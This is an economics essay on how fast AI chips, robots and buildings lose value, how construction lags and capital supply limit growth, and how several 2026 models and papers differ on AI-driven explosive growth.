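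Resale prices show what buyers think an old chip can still earn. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia chips from 2018, and tracked used-chip prices. The price of a V100 fell from $10,000 at launch to $60 in March 2026, an average of 48 percent a year. The price of an A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900, or 27 percent a year.

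| Evidence | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| Titan, recorded failures | about 4% |
| Titan, every replacement | about 11% |
| Six-year accounting life | 24% |
| A100 resale price, 2020–2026 | 27% |
| Five-year accounting life | 28% |
| *GATE*'s default | 30% |
| V100 resale price, 2018–2026 | 48% |

(The accounting lives use the conversion in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 1.65 divided by the life, which assumes that equipment loses value fastest when new.)

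Thirty percent is a reasonable estimate of how fast chips lose value, but it is several times too high as an estimate of how fast they fail.

Cao and colleagues fit a curve to the prices and conclude that chips lose value faster as they age. The evidence is weak for the V100. They bought their V100s in bulk for 215 dollars each in May 2024, which implies an annual loss of 47 percent before that date and 50 percent after it. Their price data also begin only three to four years after a chip's release, so the slow early decline in the fitted curve is an extrapolation.

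There is still good reason to expect losses to speed up near the end. Suppose a chip earns 100 dollars in its first year and costs 15 dollars a year to power and house. If competition from better chips cuts its earnings by 22 percent a year, it stops covering its running costs after about eight years, even though it still works. If running costs are 30 dollars a year, that happens after five years. The V100 is in this situation, and Cao and colleagues find that their cluster makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

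Chips also move to other uses before they leave service. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked at how long companies keep using a chip design to train frontier models, meaning the ten largest at the time by training computation. For designs from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Cao and colleagues put the typical stay in a large data centre at about three years, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement about its A100s. Another company may keep using a chip after its first owner retires it, so that retirement doesn't necessarily reduce the world's stock of compute.

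### Robots

Humanoid robots are too new to have a record like Titan's. The 15 percent depreciation rate in the three-stock example is a guess, though official American rates for equipment mostly lie between 10 and 20 percent. Robots will work much longer hours than people. A robot that can work for 20,000 hours would last ten years on a human schedule of 2,000 hours a year, but 2.3 years if it worked around the clock.

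At the prices Binder expects, even a short life would not discourage buyers. A 30,000-dollar robot does the work of about four people. At an interest rate of 30 percent, owning it costs 12,000 dollars a year if it depreciates by 10 percent a year and 24,000 if it depreciates by 50 percent. That is 3,000 or 6,000 dollars a year for each worker it replaces, compared with a wage of about 70,000.

Robots may become obsolete as fast as chips. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. If the robot gains all came from better bodies at the same price, existing robots would lose between 16 and 50 percent of their value a year. But Binder's robots get their intelligence from data centres, so better software would also improve old bodies and reduce the loss.

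### Counting obsolescence once

Suppose a new chip always costs $30,000, each year's model is 27.5 percent faster than the last (*GATE*'s starting rate of improvement), and 7 percent of chips fail each year. There are two correct ways to calculate the user cost, the cost of holding a chip for a year.

There are two ways to calculate the yearly user cost of a chip: counting chips and counting operations. If we count chips, the price of a new one is steady, but a year-old chip has lost 27 percent of its value through failure and obsolescence. At 5 percent interest, the user cost is 32 percent of the price, or about 9,600 dollars. If we count operations, depreciation is only 7 percent, because an old chip does as many operations as before until it fails, but the price of computation falls by 22 percent a year. Together these compound to the same loss of about 27 percent, so the user cost is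 again about 9,600 dollars.

Combining the 27 percent depreciation from one method with the 22 percent price fall from the other counts obsolescence twice and raises the user cost to about 14,300 dollars. With Cobb-Douglas production, investors would then want a third less compute for the same output.

When a model measures compute in operations, the relation between the rates is

$$\text{loss of resale value} = 1-(1-\delta)(1-\pi)$$

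where δ is the failure rate and π the yearly fall in the price of computation. The A100's resale loss of 27 percent, with π at 22 percent, implies that δ is about 7 percent, which lies between the two Titan figures. The V100's loss implies 34 percent, probably because its running costs have eaten up most of what it can earn.

*GATE* measures compute in operations and lets new chips improve, so its depreciation rate should count only chips that fail or that owners scrap. Epoch AI derives the rate from failures, but the documentation also describes it as the rate at which compute loses value. A user who therefore entered a rate from resale prices or company accounts would count obsolescence twice. The default is already about as high as such a rate, so entering one would change the results little.

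A depreciation rate of 7 percent would also make replacement chips cheaper. With GATE's adjustment costs, they would average 1.2 times the basic price instead of 2.3 times. If the world spent a constant amount on chips at the basic price and chips kept improving by 27.5 percent a year, the lower rate would eventually give the world about two thirds more compute.

The risk of counting obsolescence twice also arises in other models, to different degrees. In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper but never wear out, so obsolescence is counted once and physical failure is left out. Adding a depreciation rate from company accounts would count obsolescence twice. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss depreciation of 30 percent a year and a price of computation that halves every two and a half years. Using both at once is correct only if the 30 percent is physical failure. If it is a loss of resale value,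 it already includes the falling price, and the failure rate should be about 8 percent a year. The same distinction applies to the three-stock example when compute gets cheaper.

Whether old machines become obsolete depends on whether new technology improves them too. In a 1959 model by the economist Robert Solow, which the Federal Reserve (2026) contrasts with its own, new technology raises productivity only through new capital. In the Federal Reserve's model, it raises the productivity of capital of every age as more new capital comes into use. In GATE, better chip designs help only new chips, while better software helps all chips. In Berg and colleagues' model, a rise in robot productivity applies to every robot, so existing robots don't fall behind new ones.

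Trained AI models are the extreme case of assets that become obsolete without wearing out. On a marketplace where developers pay for access to many models, Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rival companies gain about four fifths of the lost share. The model is therefore a very short-lived asset for the company that trained it, but the economy can still use it for everything it did on its first day, so GATE never depreciates past training. Economic models therefore need the high depreciation rate when they describe investors' decisions, and a rate near zero when they describe what the economy can produce.

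### How much useful life matters

If investors equalise returns across assets and production is Cobb-Douglas, the stock of compute they want, relative to output, is inversely proportional to the user cost of compute. With steady chip prices and a depreciation rate of one divided by the chip's life, chips that last three years depreciate at 33 percent a year and chips that last six years at 17 percent.

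| Required return | Extra compute with a six-year life |
|---|---|
| 7% | 70% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 34% | 33% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 100% | 14% |

At a required return of 7 percent, a dollar's worth of three-year chips has to earn 40 cents a year, and a dollar's worth of six-year chips only 24. At 60 percent, they have to earn 93 and 77 cents, so the longer life saves proportionally much less. Falling chip prices also reduce the advantage of a longer life. If computation gets 22 percent cheaper each year, a six-year life raises the desired stock of chips by only about 31 percent, even at a required return of 7 percent. The dispute over chip lives therefore matters for today's balance sheets, but much less for an economy that grows explosively, because required returns there would be far higher.

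In the three-stock example, with investment split to maximise growth, halving compute's depreciation rate from 30 to 15 percent raises growth from 30 to about 35 percent a year. Lowering it to 7 percent raises growth to about 38 percent. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the same halving raises growth to 6.8 percent, which is a somewhat smaller gain in percentage points but more than doubles the growth rate.

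The split of investment changes little by comparison. When investors equalise returns, lowering compute's depreciation rate from 30 to 7 percent reduces compute's share of investment from 44 to 39 percent at 3 percent growth, and from 41 to 40 percent at 30 percent growth. Even a large error in the assumed life of chips therefore has little effect on estimates of how a fast-growing economy divides its savings.

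### Building things to wear out sooner

These calculations take the life of each asset as given, but engineers choose it. Today's buildings and machines are durable partly because interest rates are low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks what engineers would build if the economy doubled about once a year. Such an economy would grow more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would leave more resources for expansion now.

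Binder describes the trade-off with a wear function, which relates savings on capital to faster depreciation. In a simple version, engineers cut the capital needed per unit of output by a factor *f*, and the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises by a factor *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. For each dollar of capital in the original design, the yearly cost is then

$$\frac{r}{f}+\delta f^{\,n}$$

where *r* is the required return and δ is the original depreciation rate. If current designs are the cheapest possible at an interest rate of 5 percent, *n* must equal 0.05/δ.

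A building that depreciates by 3 percent a year has an *n* of 1.67. If a flimsier version needs 10 percent less capital, its yearly replacement costs are 19 percent higher. At 5 percent interest, the total yearly cost rises slightly, from 8.0 to 8.1 cents per dollar of the original building. At a required return of 80 percent, the total falls from 83 to 76 cents, because tying up money costs far more than wear.

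The cheapest design at any required return is

$$f=\left(\frac{r}{0.05}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+n}}$$

and its depreciation rate rises in proportion to *r*. At 80 percent, the building would need about a third of the original capital and lose 48 percent of its value a year. Equipment that now depreciates by 15 percent would need an eighth of its capital and wear out in a matter of months.

Binder considers the unlimited version very unrealistic. The wear function is based on how firms choose designs at ordinary interest rates, so it describes small changes much better than large ones. For example, foundations have to support a certain load, and power lines have to carry a certain current. Binder therefore also sets a limit for each type of capital, but these limits are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

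With those limits and the shortest construction times that Binder thinks robots could achieve, cheaper capital on its own raises the maximum self-reproduction rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. Both rates are continuously compounded and assume that factories run around the clock, with realistic downtime. About half of the gain comes from buildings and other structures. Computers have one of the highest limits, since a redesign could cut their capital cost by a third, but they add less than 0.005 to the growth rate because they make up so little of the capital stock. The durability of buildings therefore matters much more in Binder's model than that of chips.

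Binder combines cheaper capital with three other changes. An economy without human workers doesn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and removing them raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is most confident about this change. AI could also manage every plant more like the best ones. The 90th-percentile plant in a typical manufacturing industry gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap. Industries could also use more of the newly cheap machine labour in place of other capital. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28, or 1.41 if redesign goes as far as the engineering limits allow, so output doubles about every six months.

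Older production methods are another way to use less capital. Over the past seven decades, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which made sense when wages were rising. But this shift also more than halved the rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. If machine labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment.

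To estimate the gain, Binder lets a linear program choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods that are similar enough to compare. The program mostly chooses the oldest methods for heavy industry and those of 1987 for most machinery. When Binder includes only the goods that are easiest to compare, and removes what exists only for human workers, the rate is 1.12. With all 97 goods, better management and cheaper capital, it is between 1.69 and 1.84. The higher figures rest on weaker comparisons, because for many goods Binder has to compare inflation-adjusted sales instead of tons or kilowatt-hours.

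### Why construction time matters more at high growth

At such rates, the time it takes to build things becomes a tighter limit than the amount of capital they need. Suppose each unit of capital produces *a* new units a year, the economy reinvests everything, and new capital takes τ years to enter service. Ignoring wear, today's additions come from the output of τ years ago:

$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt}=a\,K(t-\tau)$$

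If capital grows steadily at rate *g*, then *K*(*t* − τ) is smaller than *K*(*t*) by a factor of *e*<sup>−*g*τ</sup>, so

$$g=a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

Growth appears on both sides because a faster-growing economy was smaller, relative to its current size, when it started building what it now receives.

| Growth without a lag (*a*) | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
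| 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Growth stays close to *a* when the lag is short compared with the doubling time. If the lag is long, even large improvements in *a* add little to growth. With a two-year lag, an eightfold rise in *a* raises growth less than threefold.

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that a 1 percent rise in *a* raises the growth rate by 1/(1 + *g*τ) percent, while a 1 percent cut in the lag raises it by *g*τ/(1 + *g*τ) percent. Faster construction therefore helps more than better machines once *g*τ exceeds one, meaning that the economy grows more than 2.7-fold during the wait. This requires a lag of more than three years at a growth rate of 0.3 a year, but only six months at a rate of 2.

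In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, investment delays slow a fast-growing economy less than a fixed lag would, because some investment arrives almost immediately and some much later. If growth would otherwise be 30 percent a year, an average delay of two years reduces it to 21 percent in their formula, and a fixed two-year lag reduces it to 20 percent. If growth would otherwise be 400 percent, their formula gives 120 percent and the fixed lag gives 80 percent. A few quick projects can sustain very fast growth, so the longest construction times matter less if builders have quicker alternatives.

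Binder's lags measure the time needed to make something, not the wait from order to delivery. A transformer takes about three months to build even if customers wait years for one, and a larger industry could clear the queue. For the fast case, Binder removes all time spent on regulation and assumes the shortest times that anyone has demonstrated. Concrete would still have to harden, and an advanced chip would still take about 30 days to pass through its factory, compared with about 90 now.

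Delays are especially costly for assets that become obsolete quickly. If computation gets 22 percent cheaper each year, a chip stored for a year because its data centre has no power yet loses about 22 percent of its value before it is used. A building left idle for a year loses almost nothing to obsolescence, though its owner still pays interest.

### Wear from use

All the models assume that wear depends only on age, but Titan's GPUs failed more often when they worked harder, and moving parts generally wear out with use. This changes how much a firm saves by running its equipment for longer hours. Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars, runs 2,000 hours a year and loses 10 percent of its value annually. At 5 percent interest, it costs 15 dollars a year to hold, or 0.75 cents per hour of use. If wear depends on age, running the machine for 8,000 hours a year cuts the hourly cost by 75 percent.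 If wear depends on use, the machine loses 40 percent of its value a year at those hours, and the hourly cost falls by only 25 percent.

At 60 percent interest, the savings are 75 and 64 percent. When interest rates are high, it pays to run equipment hard even if that wears it out quickly, because the money tied up in an idle machine costs more. The case is stronger for chips because they also become obsolete. A chip left idle to avoid wear still loses value, and by the time its owner needs it, a newer one will do the work for less.

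Machines wear out faster the more they are used, so a depreciation rate measured on machines that worked one shift a day is too low for machines that run around the clock. A modeller who increases operating hours should therefore also shorten the equipment's life. This adjustment matters more for robots and machine tools than for chips, because many data centres already run their chips day and night.

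## When the supply of capital is limited

Construction times limit how much new capital an economy can get in the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, replaces *GATE*'s surcharge on rapid expansion with a single number for how much more capital investors supply when returns rise. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, American growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also published in September 2026, that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

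### One kind of capital on a supply curve

In the Anthropic model, output comes from a great many task instances, such as single contract reviews:

$$Y=\left[\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\varepsilon}\,y_i^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon}\right]^{\varepsilon/(\varepsilon-1)},\qquad y_i=A\,a_{L,i}\,\ell_i+a_{K,i}\,k_i$$

Instance *i* has weight $\omega_i$ and uses labour $\ell_i$ or capital $k_i$, whichever is cheaper. The *a* terms are the productivities of labour and capital on that instance, and *A* is the stock of ideas. Labour and capital substitute perfectly within an instance, but the elasticity of substitution ε between instances is only 0.5, so the work that AI doesn't improve limits how much the rest can add to output. AI either helps a worker with an instance or takes it over, in which case capital earns the income that the worker used to earn.

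In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. There are no robots, and chips, office buildings and trucks all belong to one stock of capital that loses 5 percent of its value a year. The model therefore gives only the total amount of capital, without dividing it between compute and ordinary capital.

Investors supply that total along a curve:

$$\Delta\ln K=\kappa\,\Delta\ln u$$

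Δ is the gap from an economy without AI, *u* is the user cost of capital, and κ is the supply elasticity. Without AI, *u* is 11.5 percent a year, the sum of a 6.5 percent net return and 5 percent depreciation. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so the stock is worth 0.4/0.115, or about 3.5 times yearly output. Korinek and colleagues set κ at 3, so investors supply about 26 percent more capital if the net return rises by one percentage point. Nobody in the model decides how much to save, and some of the money may come from abroad.

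The curve comes from earlier work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth when it earns a higher return. Their long-run figure corresponds to a κ of about 6, but the economy in their model takes decades to reach it, so Korinek and colleagues halve it to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it by arguing that the capital needed for automated cognitive work is mostly compute, which investors finance in a world market and can build in a year or two.

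### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does and how much it cuts costs. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks, weighted by pay, and firms use it for 60 percent of the instances of those tasks, so it is involved in 30 percent of the work. It cuts the cost of that work by 55 percent, takes over 90 percent of it outright, and creates no new tasks for people.

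| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 0% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Net return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

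(The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 15.4 percent means that output rises by 16.6 percent.)

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI. The model gives growth of 5.3 percent based on the median respondent's answers, and about 10 percent or more for a quarter of respondents.

Most of the extreme scenario's growth comes at the end. Output in 2030 is 49 percent above its 2024 level, an average growth rate of 6.9 percent a year. During 2029 alone, the share of work done with AI rises from about 17 to 30 percent. New ideas add very little, since the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher at the end than it would have been without AI. The 15 percent growth rate comes from automating a great deal of work very quickly, and growth would fall back once automation slowed.

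Total labour income in this scenario is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Wages fall in cognitive occupations and rise elsewhere, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

### Changing the supply of capital

Korinek and colleagues call κ the one number behind these results that they neither measured nor varied between scenarios. As a test, they rerun the model with κ at 1, at 6 and at infinity, where any amount of capital is available at the old return. These are the results for the extreme scenario:

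| Supply elasticity κ | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Growth in the last year (estimate) | 11% | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Average wage relative to the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

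The test gives levels of output, so the growth rates for the other three values of κ are estimates. They assume that each gap opens with about the same timing as in the model's equations at full employment.

Cutting κ from 3 to 1 lowers growth by more than four percentage points. Capital becomes scarce, so its return rises. Because ε is below 1, firms can't easily use less of it, and its owners take a larger share of income. Workers are hurt both by losing tasks to machines and by the high price of the machines that would make their remaining work more productive. In the substantial scenario, growth varies only between about 4.5 and 6 percent over the same range of κ, and labour's share between 55.1 and 57.0 percent.

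The test doesn't include values of κ below 1, where the results change most. If κ is zero, the capital stock stays on its no-AI path. Solving the same equations for this case, ignoring unemployment, gives output only about 5 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, with growth of 3 to 4 percent in the last year and a net return of about 13 percent. Capital gets so expensive that firms use people for more than a quarter of the work that AI could take over. Nearly all of the extreme scenario's extra output therefore depends on getting the extra capital in time.

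The return on capital may also be too low. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't link it to the growth rate, and that adding a link could raise it substantially. Under the planner's rule from the first section, with *GATE*'s defaults, people whose consumption grows by 15 percent a year require a return of about 27 percent to save. Lenders abroad, whose economies may be growing slowly, would accept less.

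### The investment that 15 percent growth needs

If capital has to grow as fast as output, investment as a share of output is

$$\frac{I}{Y}=(g+\delta)\,\frac{K}{Y}$$

If capital is worth 3.5 times output and depreciates by 5 percent a year, growth of 2 percent requires investing 24.5 percent of output (0.07 × 3.5). Growth of 15 percent requires 70 percent (0.20 × 3.5), an extra 45.5 percent of output every year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) puts the whole projected AI buildout from 2025 to 2032 at an average of 3.63 percent of American GDP, about a twelfth of that extra investment.

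If investment stayed at 24.5 percent of output, capital would initially grow by 2 percent instead of 15. Because capital earns 40 percent of income, its contribution to output growth would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 6. With the same technology and the same workers, the economy would initially grow by about 10 percent instead of 15.

An economy could avoid the problem by needing less capital per unit of output. At today's investment share, it could sustain 15 percent growth if its capital were worth 1.2 times yearly output, about a third of the present ratio. In the extreme scenario, the ratio instead rises from 3.5 to 4.1 because capital replaces people.

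That makes the requirement even larger. Korinek and colleagues don't report investment, but it can be calculated from their equations. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows by about 24 percent during 2029. That growth, plus replacement of worn-out capital, takes slightly more than that year's entire GDP, so Americans would have to borrow even if they consumed nothing. Brookings' figures imply yearly output of 35 trillion dollars, so the investment would exceed the roughly 27 trillion that the whole world saves in a year. Even with κ at 1, investment in 2029 comes to about 70 percent of GDP.

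Some of this results from treating chips as if they lost value as slowly as buildings. In the extreme scenario, work that pays a person 70,000 dollars a year costs about 31,500 dollars a year when AI does it. At a user cost of 11.5 percent, that pays for 273,000 dollars' worth of capital. If the capital were chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year, the user cost would be 36.5 percent, and the same 31,500 dollars would pay for only 86,000 dollars' worth. For a given yearly cost of automated work, a short useful life therefore reduces the investment needed at the start of a boom, though the chips need replacing sooner.

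With that correction for all the capital that does newly automated work, investment in 2029 falls from slightly more than GDP to about 80 percent of it. Roughly 30 percent of the investment would go to compute and 70 percent to ordinary capital. Even if the chips were free, ordinary capital would take more than half of GDP, because a larger economy needs more buildings, vehicles and power plants for the work that machines already did. The case for a high κ is based on compute, but most of the investment would have to go into capital that takes longer to build.

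### Moll and Imas's argument

Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and expect the explosion in its capabilities to continue. But they doubt that output will rise nearly as fast, and consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

Moll and Imas suggest asking first how rich the economy will be in 15 years, because people who hear "15 percent growth" may not notice how much it implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times as rich as today. If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. For example, if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, output must then grow about 6 percent a year to double by year 15.

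This is a useful check on forecasts of sustained growth, but less useful for forecasts of a short burst. The extreme scenario has only about one year of 15 percent growth, which would make the economy about 15 percent richer.

Their next step concedes the theory. A textbook growth model can produce an explosion with innocuous-looking parameters once capital can replace labour. Moll and Imas then list five assumptions behind such results and argue that reality is unlikely to satisfy them all:

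1. automation is fast and covers the whole economy;
2. people keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates;
3. someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it;
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value;
5. technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The second assumption concerns the work that stays with people. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. As automated goods get cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever remains expensive. Jones and Tonetti find the same effect in a model they fitted to American data. Capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, so moving tasks to machines is worthwhile, but growth still speeds up very slowly. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic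 paper.

A rough estimate based on the Anthropic model is that if AI did 30 percent of people's work for free, output per worker would only about double once capital and workers had fully adjusted. Spread over 15 years, that adds less than 5 percentage points to annual growth. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that AI is becoming a digital worker in some fields, such as software engineering. The economy could accumulate such workers through investment, which would ease the drag from slow-growing human labour. But this helps only with tasks that digital workers can do, and it makes growth depend even more on investment.

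The third assumption concerns slow investment. Firms build factories and data centres because they expect customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who lose their jobs to machines also buy the products. If sales fall, owners have little reason to buy more machines.

The extreme scenario gives this worry limited support. Workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, so their spending need not collapse. If investment took 70 percent of output, the main buyers would be other firms, as in Binder's economy. But if firms stopped expecting future customers, investment would fall, and current demand would fall with it. Korinek and colleagues leave out such demand effects.

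Double-digit growth can occur without the fifth assumption, which concerns research, although Moll and Imas say that all five need to hold. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from research, but such growth would be hard to sustain for decades without explosive research.

They suspect that people in AI expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, and perhaps because they find the mathematics of growth theory appealing. These explanations may be true, but they aren't evidence about the growth rate.

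Moll has also bet 40,000 dollars that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll's side risks four dollars to win one, so it is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20 percent. Moll would lose the bet in the final year of the extreme scenario.

### What they disagree about

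The two positions are compatible in principle. Korinek and colleagues say that today's data can't rule out any of their scenarios, and Moll and Imas call double-digit growth extremely unlikely. Moll and Imas cite the Anthropic model as support, because only its extreme scenario produces growth that high.

The main disagreement is about the speed of automation. For any κ from 1 to infinity, growth is at least 10 percent in the extreme scenario and at most about 6 percent in the substantial one, which is already close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The two scenarios differ in how much work AI does by 2030 and how much it cuts costs. The capital-supply curve is unlikely to be the main point of dispute, since Moll helped devise it.

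Capital becomes decisive only if automation is fast. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work within 15 years, at the extreme scenario's cost savings, while physical work stays with people. The Anthropic equations, with full employment and 2 percent ordinary growth, then give these averages:

| Supply elasticity κ | Output relative to the no-AI path after 15 years | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
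| 3 | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 6 | 3.1 times | 10% |
| Infinite | 4.1 times | 12% |

This extends the model well past 2030, where the original analysis stops because it leaves out robots. But it shows that human tasks alone don't keep growth in single digits over Moll and Imas's horizon. For growth to stay that low, either automation has to be slower than assumed here or capital has to be limited.

A low κ can mean that people won't save enough or that nobody can build fast enough, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. Saving could respond strongly. Caballero (2026) argues that AI's gains go disproportionately to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer, so the boom helps fund itself. But the boom also needs high asset prices, which last only while investors share the same optimistic beliefs. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual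 Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the two growth rates in a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde differ because of how saving responds. But even if owners in the extreme scenario saved all their capital income, they would save about 55 percent of GDP, well short of what the scenario needs in its last year.

The time needed to build capital looks like the tighter limit until 2030. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, models AI hardware and conventional capital separately. The stock of AI hardware closes half the gap to its long-run level in about seven quarters, whereas conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. A κ of 3 by 2030 is therefore plausible for chips but optimistic for everything else. Delays also raise the investment needed. If capital takes a year on average to enter service, 15 percent growth requires investing 81 percent of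 output instead of 70 percent. In Binder's fully automated economy, described in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, saving more eventually stops helping because the factories that make capital goods are already at full capacity.

Slow construction is a weaker objection to rapid growth over 10 to 15 years, because most factories and power plants take far less time to build. Moll and Imas's claim about that whole period therefore depends mostly on firms adopting AI slowly and people keeping many of their tasks. Their case against 15 percent growth by 2030 is stronger, because even if AI could do half of all tasks by then, the economy would probably lack the buildings, power and equipment to go with it.

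## What actual AI investment implies about returns

The models so far start with what AI can do and work out how much people would invest. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start with investment and work out what AI would have to do to justify it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about 380 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI capital has to become roughly 2.7 times as productive for the spending to pay off.

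### From spending to productivity

Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else, each with the production function

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

where *z* is productivity, *K* is the sector's capital and α is one third. AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year and other capital 7 percent. Productivity in the AI sector is constant except in rare booms, when it jumps by a factor *M*.

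The last dollar invested in AI is assumed to just break even, meaning that it earns the return investors require and nothing more. Its marginal product then equals the user cost *r* + δ, so the stock that companies want is

$$K = z\left(\frac{\alpha}{r+\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The desired stock is proportional to productivity, *z*. If the required return doesn't change, it cancels out when the stocks before and after are compared, so a 2.7-fold rise in the desired stock implies a 2.7-fold rise in *z*. This also means that the return investors expect can't be inferred from the spending. Wachter and Wachter assume it is 15 percent a year after inflation.

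The five companies invested 155 billion dollars in 2022. If that only replaced what wore out, they owned 155/0.25 = 620 billion dollars of AI capital. Wachter and Wachter suppose that a boom then occurred just before 2024, that the companies closed the whole gap in the first year, and that they replaced worn-out capital for the next three. Total investment *I* over the four years is

$$I = K_0\left[(M-1+\delta)+3\delta M\right]$$

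which gives

$$M=\frac{I/K_0+1-\delta}{1+3\delta}=\frac{2452/620+0.75}{1.75}\approx 2.7$$

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter stresses that the factor applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. The AI sector's output would rise by 93 percent immediately and by the full factor of 2.7 once its capital caught up. At a user cost of 40 percent, the larger stock of about 1.7 trillion dollars has to earn about 670 billion dollars a year, of which about 420 billion covers depreciation.

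Of the $2,452 billion in the formula, $1,090 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had given a formal forecast. The same method gives a factor of 2.0 with only the 2024 to 2026 figures.

### Growth and required returns

The 2.7 figure includes only the boom that the companies seem to believe has already happened. Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

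| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Gain in GDP from AI | AI sector's share of output | AI investment afterwards (billion dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. The even odds reflect complete uncertainty, not an estimate. Even in the singularity scenario, AI adds less than 7 percent a year on average over the seven years from 2024, far short of explosive growth. The gains could be larger because the model leaves out any benefit that cheaper AI brings to other industries.

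After 2030, the chance of a boom in the model falls to 4 percent a year, based on share prices. Dividends on large American companies are about 1 percent of the share price, so investors who require an 8 percent return must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. A 4 percent annual chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives the AI sector that average growth rate. This step is shaky because the dividends come from the whole stock market, but the model attributes their growth to AI alone.

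The economy's growth rate approaches the same 7 percent as the AI sector comes to dominate it, but the simulated paths vary widely around the average. In 44 percent of them, no boom occurs in the 20 years after 2030. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to output by 2050, with an 80 percent range of 5 to 58 percent.

This uncertainty affects the returns investors demand. With a risk aversion of 3, a moderate dislike of uncertain consumption, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6 to 4.2 percent when AI dominates the economy. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding risky assets, rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. At the AI shares in the table, the premium is at most 1 percent.

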